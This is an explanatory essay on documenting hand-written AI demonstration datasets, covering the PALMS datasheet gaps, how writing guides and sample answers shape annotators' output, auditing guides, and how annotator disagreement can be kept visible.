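| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Each average is based on 15 answers. The biggest gain, 1.8 points, was in the category about beauty and likeability, and the smallest, 0.21, was in terrorism. The paper prints five of the 10 targeted pairs in full. Two of these are about being beautiful or likeable, and none is about terrorism or sex. The model seems to have improved most where the set had the closest examples, but an outsider can't test this without seeing the other prompts.

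The ratings measure agreement with OpenAI's positions, and an answer with a respectable score could still be bad. The PALMS model's answer to a pupil's question about a teacher's sexual abuse identified the abuse and suggested people to tell, but it also included the claim that the pupil should be grateful to have a choice. Solaiman and Dennison chose this answer because its score was close to the category average, and they call the claim about gratitude actively harmful.

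None of the six control snippets printed in the paper is a question with an answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the values from that of practice in answering questions. Four of the six read like news agency reports, although the paper describes the control text as coming from books and Wikipedia. The researchers suggest a further control, a set written to express the opposite values. The paper reports no model trained on the 70 broad pairs alone, so the contribution of the 10 targeted pairs is unknown.

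They also infer that larger models will need fewer examples to change as much, but this is a guess, because the main experiment used the same 80 pairs at every size. Side effects on ability were small. Scores on 18 tests of arithmetic, language and knowledge changed by about two points at most. Tests of word associations gave odder results. The word the largest model most often linked with Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

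### A datasheet for PALMS

The paper came without a datasheet, but it and the announcement contain enough to fill in much of one.

| Part | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | A test of whether a small set can make GPT-3 follow chosen values; paid for by OpenAI; prompted by a customer's needs | The customer's name, and any influence it had on the positions |
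| Composition | 80 question-answer pairs in US English, 40 to 340 words an answer, about 120 KB in all | All 70 broad answers and all but two of the broad prompts; five of the 10 targeted pairs |
| Collection | Prompts by the two researchers, answers by a hired writer; outlines for the 10 targeted prompts | Dates, pay, and the writer's background |
| Processing | Checks and changes by the researchers to the broad answers | Which answers they changed, and the earlier wording |
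| Uses | Research on eight sizes of GPT-3; a warning that the positions reflect a US point of view | Whether the customer or any later OpenAI model used the set |
| Distribution | A footnote saying that OpenAI's data policy prevents sharing of the broad prompts and answers | What the policy says, and a licence for the published pairs |
| Maintenance | One round of revision | Version numbers, a list of corrections, a named maintainer |

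The largest gap is the withheld text, which makes up seven-eighths of the set. The published pairs may not be typical of it. The full set is 120 KB, or roughly 1,500 characters a pair, but the five pairs printed in full average well under half of that, so the withheld answers are probably much longer. Without the withheld text, nobody outside OpenAI can check Solaiman and Dennison's report that 34 of their 40 test questions had no similar prompt in the training set.

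The paper reports the gender, race and age of the raters, 74% of whom were white and none older than 54, but gives no such details about the writer or the two researchers, who had far more say in what the model learned. It is also unclear how much of the text the writer composed, because the writing guide calls for rewriting an existing answer and encourages the use of passages from Wikipedia. If the writer followed it, someone else may have drafted the answers, and some sentences may come from Wikipedia.

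A datasheet for the whole set would leave some questions unanswered even about the published pairs. One prompt reads "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline treats this as a medical question, with instructions to refer the person to a licensed professional and not to encourage remedies such as essential oils. The finished answer never mentions a doctor, but treats the person as someone in danger and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline. Most people would probably think the writer's version better, and it fits the position on abuse. But it departs from the instructions on a serious matter, and the paper doesn't say who decided this or whether the researchers noticed.

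### A full record for one answer

The answer to the beauty prompt shows what a record for each example would add. Below, "paper" marks what Solaiman and Dennison published, "gap" marks what they did not publish, and "reconstruction" marks a guess at what a team would have to supply from memory.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | "What makes a person beautiful?" An appendix has "beautiful/ugly" instead. | Paper; gap as to which wording the model saw |
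| Reply | Attractiveness is highly subjective and varies between people, cultures and generations. Some people look at facial features, others at personality, and others at body shape and size. | Paper, shortened |
| Author | A hired professional writer, following the researchers' outline | Paper; gap as to the name |
| Reviewer | Unknown. The researchers mention checking the broad answers, but not the targeted ones. | Gap |
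| Rule served | Oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and likeability; treat attractiveness as subjective. | Paper |
| Rationale note | Endorsing one standard could reinforce unhealthy or unattainable ideals. The reply therefore lists several things that people value, without ranking them. | First sentence from the paper; second a reconstruction |
| Rejected alternatives | Naming traits that many people find attractive, which is more informative but could sound like a standard. Telling the user that looks don't matter, which avoids the question. | Reconstruction |
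| Dissent | The rule has two halves, and the reply serves only one. It calls beauty subjective but opposes no unhealthy standard, and it ends on body shape and size. | Reconstruction |
| Version | Added because the category had shown weak results; no date, number or edit history | Paper; gap |

Putting the rule next to the reply makes it easy to see that the reply omits half of what the rule requires. The reply also breaks the writing guide, since it has 84 words, below the minimum of 100, and no closing summary. Two of the other four published answers are also too short, so either the researchers relaxed the guide or nobody enforced it. With a version field, a reviewer could tell which.

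The trained model's behaviour suggests that the reply's structure also mattered. When the researchers asked the largest PALMS model who the most beautiful person is, its answer followed the demonstration's pattern, listing what some people believe, then other people, then "still others". The last group was people who judge beauty by race or nationality. Solaiman and Dennison comment that the answer still describes ways of standardising beauty. Neither the outline nor the guide called for a list of criteria, so the list was probably the writer's idea. A single answer can't prove that the model learned the pattern from this demonstration, but a writer who had to justify the list in a rationale note might have reconsidered it.

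### What public datasets leave out

In practice, dataset documentation is weakest on how people made the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 each from the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. It checked each dataset's download page against a list of fields taken largely from the datasheet questions. Each applicable field scored 1 if the information was on the page and 0 if it wasn't, and the dataset's score was the average. Very few datasets scored above 50%.

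The section on uses was the most complete, followed by motivation, and the sections on collection and processing were the weakest. Almost all the datasets (95%) described earlier uses, but only 53% explained how the creators had acquired the data and 39% explained how they had processed it. Just 8% had information about the data collectors and their pay, and 2% named uses to avoid. None listed errors or explained what happens to older versions.

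The study measured only whether information was present, not whether it was correct. Selecting datasets by popularity favours older ones, and the work first appeared in a 2023 conference volume, so documentation habits may have improved since. Few of the datasets probably resembled a demonstration set, so the findings apply only by analogy. Still, the missing information is the kind that matters most for a hand-written set, where the main things to know are who wrote the replies and how they decided what to say.

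Rondina and colleagues found that dataset creators usually documented whatever the repository's form had a field for. Every dataset on OpenML and UCI stated its licence and terms of use, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. All the Hugging Face datasets had information about updates, but none on OpenML or UCI did. If the same holds for demonstrations, putting a field for the rationale note next to the field for the reply would lead more authors to write one than a policy asking them to document their work.

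### Will anyone fill it in honestly?

A required box can also produce empty answers. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy finished Data Cards from similar datasets, leave in answers that were wrong for their own, and write "N/A" when they were unsure. Years earlier, Bender and Friedman had imagined a compulsory standard leading researchers to reuse old datasets because they could copy the existing statements. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and found that developers make limited use of documentation standards and often leave the forms incomplete, largely because of the effort. She cites a 2022 study of model cards, a similar form for models, in which fewer than one card in five had anything under risks, limitations and biases.

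Companies have reasons to write little. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet always takes time and may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. There is also little solid evidence that the effort is worthwhile. The case for Data Cards rests mainly on two case studies by their designers. One card took about 20 hours, and writing it led the team to rethink how it had selected its data. This delayed the project but, in the designers' view, improved the dataset. The designers leave measuring the cards' value to future work.

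Writing rationale notes for a small set doesn't take long. If each note took five minutes, the 80 PALMS answers would take less than seven hours, and the 200 examples hand-written for LIMA about 17. Writing the notes alongside the replies also helps. In both of the Data Cards case studies, the team left the documentation until the dataset was finished, which made it feel like much more work.

Notes on single replies are also harder to fake by copying, because a note about a landlord's deposit makes no sense beside a question about beauty. Authors could still use stock phrases such as "follows the rule on threats". A reviewer can catch these by asking whether the note would fit a rejected alternative equally well. For example, "The assistant should be helpful and careful" fits both the chosen landlord reply and the rejected refusal, so it doesn't explain the choice as "I rejected a full refusal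 because the user has a good claim" does.

A language model could write 80 plausible notes in a few minutes, but it would be guessing at the writers' reasons. Software can safely fill in dates, word counts and edit histories. Readers of Data Cards objected strongly to automating the fields that contain assumptions or rationales. Gebru and colleagues reject automation for the whole datasheet, because its main purpose is to make creators reflect.

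At five minutes each, notes on the replies to InstructGPT's 12,725 training prompts would take more than 1,000 hours. A team with a set that large would probably record the author, rule and version for every reply, and write full notes only where the rule left the author a real choice or a reviewer objected.

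## How do writing guides and their sample answers shape what gets written?

Some features of a reply come from the writing guide, and the author may never have thought about them. Writers often copy the form of the guide's sample answers as well as their point.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this instruction bias in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They examined 14 benchmarks, which are collections of questions for training and testing language models. Crowd workers had written the questions from instructions containing about eight samples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers looked for sequences of two or more words that recurred in the samples, merged near-identical ones, and called the most frequent the dominant pattern. Then they searched the workers' questions for it.

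On average, 72.7% of the samples followed the dominant pattern, and so did 60.5% of the finished items. The figures varied widely, as in these five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Samples with the pattern | Finished training items with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClariQ | "Are you", "Would you" or "Do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% |
| DROP | "How many" field goals, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% |
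| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57% |
| HybridQA | "Which is" and variants | 29.4% | 25.7% |
| MultiRC | "What is" and variants | 14.3% | 38.4% |

In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' training items than in the samples. Parmar and colleagues note that these five had relatively many samples, and suggest that adding more doesn't necessarily help. The evidence for this is thin, because MultiRC, one of the five, had only seven samples, while HybridQA had 17 and showed no such increase.

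These counts can't prove that the samples caused the pattern, since "What is" is a common way to start a question in English. The researchers therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the samples. For a task about how long events last, 68% of the questions used "how long" when the students had samples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref, 32% of the questions used "What is the name" with samples and 8% without. The students also used fewer patterns when they had samples, four instead of ten in one task and five instead of nine in the other.

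The samples evidently had a large effect, but "how long" was common without them too, so simply counting the pattern exaggerates the guide's influence. The experiment also had only ten participants, and the paper doesn't specify whether the same students wrote under both conditions.

### What models learned from the patterns

To measure the effect on models, Parmar and colleagues took seven of the benchmarks and trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. The smaller models scored 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest, a relative loss of 24.5%. On the DROP benchmark, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Larger models lost only 8.3%, but the team didn't test any of them on DROP. Without that benchmark, the smaller models would have lost about 16%.

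Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers trained on all the questions, including those without the pattern. The drop was then 7.1% for the smaller models and 2.6% for the larger ones. A second model family, BART, still lost about 10% at both sizes. This is fairly good news for someone commissioning a set, because a minority of examples that break the pattern may prevent much of the damage. Using one guide for both the training examples and the test is still risky, because the score will be too high if both follow the same pattern.

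### Models that recognise the writer

Writers also have their own habits, and a model can learn these annotator artefacts as if they were part of the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a small number of crowd workers had written most of the text. When they attached a code identifying the writer to each example, accuracy rose on all three datasets by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although one of the increases could easily have been chance.

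A model trained to predict who wrote each example identified the most prolific writers well in two of the datasets. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples, and the model identified that person's work with a score of 0.8 out of 1. It did poorly on MNLI, where 380 people wrote about 400,000 examples.

In the last test, the model answered questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. The researchers held out five groups of OpenBookQA writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether these writers had written harder questions, they moved 10% to 30% of a held-out writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions themselves weren't especially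 hard.

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. LIMA tried something similar by splitting its writers into two groups, but the groups had talked beforehand. A demonstration set written by four people probably reflects its writers' personal habits more strongly than any of these datasets. If a team records who wrote each reply, it can leave out one person's replies, train again and see whether the assistant changes.

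### Experiments that change the instructions

*Don't Blame the Annotator* compares using samples with using none. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) also varied the kind of sample in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*. They asked crowd workers to reword sentences, collected 2,600 paraphrases under 13 conditions, and scored each for accuracy and for how much its word sequences differed from the original.

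| Samples shown to the workers | Correct rewordings | Difference from the original (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to words and sentence structure | 74% | 68 |
| Changes to words only | 90% | 55 |
| None | 84% | 63 |

Workers who saw cautious samples wrote cautiously and made fewer mistakes. Removing the samples did not produce the most varied writing. A version that paid a bonus for originality scored 69, barely above the 68 for the standard version, which paid workers for matching someone else's sentence. Choosing better samples therefore seems more promising than dropping them or offering bonuses.

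Giving people more freedom can reduce the variety of their answers. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, compared more than 130,000 judgements about how pairs of sentences connect. People who could insert any linking word gave less diverse answers than people who chose from a fixed list. Other methods increase variety more reliably. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) describes crowdsourcing projects that got more varied paraphrases by banning certain words or showing workers the most unusual earlier answers. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each writer a different random selection.

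Variety in a demonstration set is useful only in features that aren't required. If an assistant should always say what it left out of a message, every sample should do that, but the samples can differ in subject, length, opening and layout. Writers are then less likely to mistake an incidental feature for a requirement.

Several larger experiments measured labels instead of written text. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 people rated news articles for four kinds of bias, using randomly assigned definitions. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 on a six-point scale when the definition was about word choice, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. For the other three kinds, the choice of definition changed the average by at most about a third of a point. Explaining the same concept at greater length made little difference.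 Four language models also rated the articles, and the choice of definition usually affected their ratings more than people's.

Even the layout of a form can change how people label text. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of one labelling task, with the same tweets and definitions. The share of labels marking a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8%, when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, to 33.5%, when people answered the hate speech question for all their tweets before starting on offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions.

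Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that a checklist can overstate how often people think a rule has been broken. They invented simple rules, such as a code for dogs in an apartment building. Some people judged whether a photo broke the rule. Others only said whether it showed prohibited features, such as a large dog, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. The checklist produced 15 to 20 percentage points more violations for pets and school meals, and less than 8 more for clothing and online comments. Models trained on the checklist answers also flagged too many violations. If the same is true of replies, a reviewer who ticks a box for "mentions legal action" will reject more of them than one who judges whether the reply makes an improper threat.

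### One view or many?

A guide can aim to make everyone apply the same view, or to find out what each person thinks. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its content policy, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs descriptive ones. If the makers of a dataset don't choose between the two approaches, the labels will neither apply one view consistently nor record a meaningful range of views.

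The researchers illustrated this by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets. One group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, and pairs of people agreed 73.9% of the time on average. Another group was asked whether the tweet met the criteria for hate speech, but had only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The third group had a detailed guide and agreed 93.7% of the time. People given the short definition were thus about as divided as those given none. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wessel and colleagues' finding that length hardly matters, because their longer definitions explained the same concept more fully, whereas a detailed guide can also settle difficult cases.

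An example set that teaches behaviour mostly needs a prescriptive guide, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't keep different authors' views separate. If half the authors help a tenant write to the landlord and half refuse, the training loss for that prompt is lowest when the model gives each kind of reply half the time, so the reply a user gets depends on chance. The authors need a common rule for what to refuse, when to warn and how to treat a false premise, because users should be able to rely on an assistant's decisions about these.

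The main objection is that someone has to choose the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude minority views if the people who hold them have no part in writing the guide. But a short guide leaves the choice to whoever writes each reply, and outsiders can't challenge a position that nobody has written down. Before settling on a rule, a developer can use descriptive collection to ask many people how they would answer the tenant. The method also suits matters where the developer wants a range, such as ways to begin a story.

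The developer of a prescriptive set should disclose the full guide, who chose its positions, whom they consulted, and which questions they left to the writers' judgement. For a descriptive set, outsiders need to know who the writers were, whom they were supposed to represent, the exact question they answered, and every answer they gave. If the developer later picks one answer per prompt for training, the set has become prescriptive, and the developer should record the reasons for each choice. Many sets will be prescriptive about refusals and leave tone open, which is fine if the guide makes clear which parts are prescriptive.

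People who are given a prescriptive guide don't always use it. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, had four people sort sentences into subjective and objective ones. The pair who worked in the usual way reported relying increasingly on their own criteria and consulting the guide mainly for hard cases. The other pair had to name the guideline that applied to each sentence. When they chose different guidelines, they usually still agreed on the label, so the labels alone would not have shown that they read the guide differently. Sorting 100 sentences took 150 minutes when people named the guideline and 60 when they didn't, a difference of nearly a minute per sentence. A study of four people can't settle much, but it gives a rough estimate of the extra time needed to fill in the "rule served" field in a demonstration's record.

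### How far this applies to chatbot replies

There seems to be no published experiment in which people write chatbot replies under different guides. In the closest studies, people wrote questions or paraphrases, usually one sentence at a time. The labelling studies are less comparable because a label has no opening, tone or length to copy.

Recent work on guides for writing replies either describes a project or tests guides given to models. Pęzik and colleagues had more than 50 employees, nearly all with degrees in linguistics or other humanities, writing for the Polish PLLuM models. New writers trained for four weeks and the team met weekly, while the guidelines changed throughout the project. These measures were meant to keep the writing consistent, but the team didn't compare them with an alternative.

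In *PersonaFactory* (2026), a model rewrote assistant replies according to a style description chosen to suit the user. In a pilot with 604 conversations, judgements favoured the matched style over a random one by 60.0% to 39.9%. The finished training examples don't include the style description, so readers see only its effects. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an earlier test of the principles used in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against written rules. A single principle about doing what is good for humanity worked fairly well, but specific principles gave developers more control over particular behaviours.

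Writers probably copy sample replies too, and the samples in a reply guide are longer and offer more to copy. The percentages don't carry over, however. Professional writers with weeks of training may copy less than crowd workers do, and the models in the older experiments were tiny by current standards. The largest T5 model that Parmar and colleagues used had 770 million parameters, and their larger models were generally less sensitive to the patterns. However, a larger model that is unaffected by an accidental pattern in a quiz may still reproduce one in its own replies, because the pattern is part of what it is trained to write.

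### Auditing a guide

An auditor first needs every version of the guide, with dates. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a team labelling anti-autistic language rewrote its definitions in the fourth round, after discussing disagreements. Labels from before and after the change are based on slightly different definitions, and an auditor could not tell this without the old text.

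The archive should cover everything the writers saw, including training slides, forms and screen layouts. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco first defined categories such as harassment in three separate documents: a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt for a model. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. The archive should also include writing software. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that automatic suggestions made Indian and American participants' writing more alike, so a writer who accepts them is in effect following a second guide.

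Auditors should next compare patterns in the samples with those in the finished set. They should list the patterns before opening the set, or they will be tempted to keep only those that match. They also need a baseline, because of the problem with "how long". Here is an invented count for a guide with five sample replies and a set of 200. For the baseline, new writers answered 50 of the same prompts using the guide's rules but not its samples.

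| Pattern | Guide samples | Finished set | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens with sympathy | 4 of 5 (80%) | 118 of 200 (59%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Contains a bulleted list | 3 of 5 (60%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Suggests seeing a professional | 0 of 5 (0%) | 66 of 200 (33%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Sympathetic openings are 35 percentage points more common in the set than in the baseline, or about 70 replies. Chance could account for roughly 14 points either way in samples this small, so the difference is probably real. The bulleted lists did not spread from the samples. The advice to see a professional is common, but it must come from the rules, the prompts or the writers' own habits. If nobody decided that the assistant should open with sympathy, the team can change the samples and edit some of the replies before training.

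Counting words will miss some patterns. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, labeled each part of a supportive message by its function, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings or giving advice, and then looked for common sequences. One short sequence, paraphrasing or validating followed by advice or information, matched about 90% of the replies from three models and 61% of those by people. An auditor could label a guide's samples this way. Doing so would have revealed the list of criteria in the PALMS answer about beauty, which no search for a fixed phrase would find.

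A newcomer can show how much of the team's practice is missing from the guide. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), researchers gave three versions of their instructions to different groups of annotators and refused to answer questions about the content. An auditor could test a demonstration set in a similar way by giving someone from outside the project the guide and 20 prompts, without the existing replies, and having them write answers alone. The auditor would then compare the decisions in the two sets of answers, not the wording. If the newcomer refuses to write to the landlord and the original author agreed to, either the guide leaves the question open or the team settled it somewhere else. Two or three newcomers are better than one, because one person's choices may only reflect personal taste.

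Language models can do a cheaper first pass. Berlin and Swanda give the same definition to models from different companies and treat each disagreement as a sign of a gap in the definition, which a person then fills with a written ruling. Models can also search for contradictions. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split OpenAI's published Model Spec into 405 rules and had a model look for pairs that no reply could satisfy. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, the assistant must leave alone any text the user didn't ask it to change, but must also produce code that runs. If a user asks only for comments on broken code, an author must break one rule or the other, and the finished reply won't show that the rules conflicted.

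Teams settle many such questions in meetings and chat rooms, and the answers affect later replies without being added to the guide. Annotators also come to interpret the same guidelines differently as they work, according to earlier findings cited in *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021). A log of clarifications should therefore give the date, the question, the answer, who decided, and which existing replies need rechecking. An entry for the landlord case might read: "4 March. Is mentioning small claims court a threat? No, it is a lawful step. Decided by the policy lead. Recheck the 14 replies about debts written before today."

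## Whose judgement does the set record, and how can disagreement stay visible?

A log of clarifications records a team's decisions but not who disagreed with them. Suppose the policy lead rules that a message mentioning small claims court is not a threat, but one writer still thinks an assistant shouldn't draft it. The finished demonstration contains only the lead's view, so an outsider can't tell whether everyone shared it or one person overruled four others.

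Research on annotator disagreement deals mostly with labels, so it applies to written replies only by analogy.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

People who build datasets have usually treated disagreement as a fault to remove by majority vote or added instructions. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that it often carries information. They asked crowd workers how two highlighted terms in a medical sentence were related. Workers had no trouble with a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over another, which said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War and that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. The split showed that the sentence was unclear, which a single worker's answer could not have shown.

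Aroyo and Welty also criticise collecting only one judgement per item. They note that in many datasets, more than 90% of the examples are seen by only one person. In their own tests, the spread of answers did not stabilise until about 15 people had judged each sentence. Hiring experts didn't remove the problem, since their medical experts agreed with one another on just 30% of the sentences.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that only one answer can be right. If someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and she says she is just mad at her agent, one annotator might take this as a yes and another as a no, and both readings would be reasonable. Plank distinguishes such variation from errors like slips of attention. She urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a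 small part of a dataset, and suggests collecting written reasons too.

Aroyo and Welty also distrust detailed guidelines. One guide required annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under that rule, annotators agreed on a poor answer: that a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital placed her in the capital. A prescriptive guide for demonstrations could likewise produce agreement on poor answers.

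### Carelessness, unclear rules and different values

A product team could reasonably argue for putting one reply in the training file, because an assistant has to do something when a tenant asks for help and cannot hand over a tally of votes. This doesn't justify deleting the other answers from the team's records.

A second objection is that some disagreement comes from people not paying attention. A rough estimate of how much comes from DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They threw out the work of 19 raters, or 15%, for reasons such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. These tests can wrongly exclude careful raters, because someone who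 sincerely found every conversation harmless would also give them all the same label. The researchers acknowledge that telling sincere differences from noise needs more work.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. A majority vote treats them alike, but the paper gives each its own remedy. If annotators misunderstood the task or did it badly, they need better training and checks. If the rule is ambiguous, whoever wrote it should clarify it. If people hold different values, the developer has to deliberate about whose view to adopt.

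The last two causes are hard to separate in practice, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. For example, the rule "Do not write threats" leaves unclear whether an angry tenant's warning about going to small claims court counts as a threat. Whoever settles that question also decides how much to trust the tenant with a legal warning.

### How much people differ

After removing unreliable raters, Aroyo and colleagues still had 104 judgements of every conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". *SimBench* (2025) reprints an item from a larger companion set, which raters in India and the United States judged. In the item, a person says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One rater might find this considerate, while another might find it cold or even harmful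 to someone in distress.

In-house safety experts also judged the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts write the raters' guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard. A team that used only one of the two groups would not have seen this disagreement.

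Differences between demographic groups are harder to summarise because they depend on how agreement is measured. On one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did, while on two others white raters did. Anyone who reports that a group is united or divided should therefore say which measure they used.

Specialists with similar training can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 language model replies to invented mental health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters agree about which replies are better, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight things they rated. A common minimum is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies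 on ADHD.

Part of this may be statistical, because the intraclass correlation falls when the replies are all of similar quality, even if the raters differ only slightly. But the psychiatrists' ratings also differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one emphasised culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the psychiatrists' scores gives a result that matches nobody's clinical judgement.

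The study had only three raters, too few to show how common such splits are among psychiatrists. But if a company asked three psychiatrists who disagreed in this way to write a hundred demonstrations each, the set could teach three different ways of answering a suicidal user. All the demonstrations would look expert, and readers wouldn't see the disagreement because no two psychiatrists would have answered the same prompt.

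### Who gets to choose

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how the choice of judges affects everyone else. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who were encouraged to discuss values and controversial subjects. In the opening turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines about what a good answer was.

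The rankings depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. People with different views also rated answers differently when they had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists. The models date from 2023 and had to answer in about 50 words, so the rankings themselves are obsolete.

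Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from their US or UK sample, took the model the group rated highest, and measured how well it suited the whole population. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited people poorly. A group of 100 white Americans chose well for the population on average, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group chose.

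No model suited everyone. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of winning against three others. That is far above the 25% expected if choices were random, but most people preferred one of the others.

The people who write a set by hand are also a small group choosing for others, often fewer than ten. The comparison is imperfect, since PRISM's participants gave their own preferences, while example writers usually follow a guide and can consider other people's needs. Still, nothing in the simulation suggests that four colleagues would happen to represent the public.

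### Training on each person's answers

When the examples are labels, a developer can keep each person's judgement separate until after training. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled as hateful or not, with about three labels per post. They trained a standard model on the majority label. They also trained a model with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, and took the majority vote of its 18 predictions.

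The second model predicted the human majority slightly better, scoring 59.5 out of 100 against 57.3. Davani and colleagues suggest this is because different people label different posts, so the majority may mark a phrase as hateful in one post and harmless in the next. Each person is probably more consistent than the majority. The second model took 22.3 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for the first.

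On a second dataset, which covered six emotions, the separate outputs beat the standard model on only two. Many annotators had labelled too little for the model to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the separate outputs did better on four of the six emotions, but the ranges of scores still overlapped. The clearer benefit was that the spread of the model's predictions could warn of disagreement and error. On both datasets, this spread generally matched human disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. On the hate speech data, it was also more than three times as large when the model was wrong as when it was right.

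This method won't transfer directly to a small demonstration set, because annotators in the hate speech dataset labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas an author may write 50 replies. But the patchwork problem does carry over when authors divide similar prompts between them.

### Why demonstrations hide disagreement

A label file with five votes per item shows where annotators disagreed, until someone combines the votes into a single label. A demonstration usually has only one author, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

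Editing removes further traces of disagreement, because a reviewer who rewrites a reply merges two people's judgements into one text. LIMA reports 78% agreement between its authors, but that figure measures agreement about finished replies and is no substitute for a second draft.

The way a team divides the work can also hide differences between authors. If one author writes all the medical replies and another writes all the legal ones, a difference in how cautious they are will look like a difference between medicine and law. Assigning prompts at random within each subject would let a reviewer compare how often each author refuses, even if only one author answers each prompt.

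### Four ways to recover the missing answers

The most direct remedy is independent double writing, in which two authors answer the same prompt from the same guide without seeing each other's drafts. A team with 200 demonstrations might do this for 40, including all the prompts about serious harm and a random selection of the rest. The random selection matters because authors don't always know which prompts are contentious. At 20 minutes a reply, the extra work would take about 13 hours.

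A third person can then choose between the drafts without knowing who wrote which, so that a senior colleague's reply doesn't win on reputation. The person choosing should be able to answer "either" or "neither", and should judge the decision separately from the style. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators comparing models' replies often split over length, layout and refusals, and even over which of two refusals is better. A single overall preference would mix disagreements about style with disagreements about refusals. The team should keep both drafts, whichever one it trains on.

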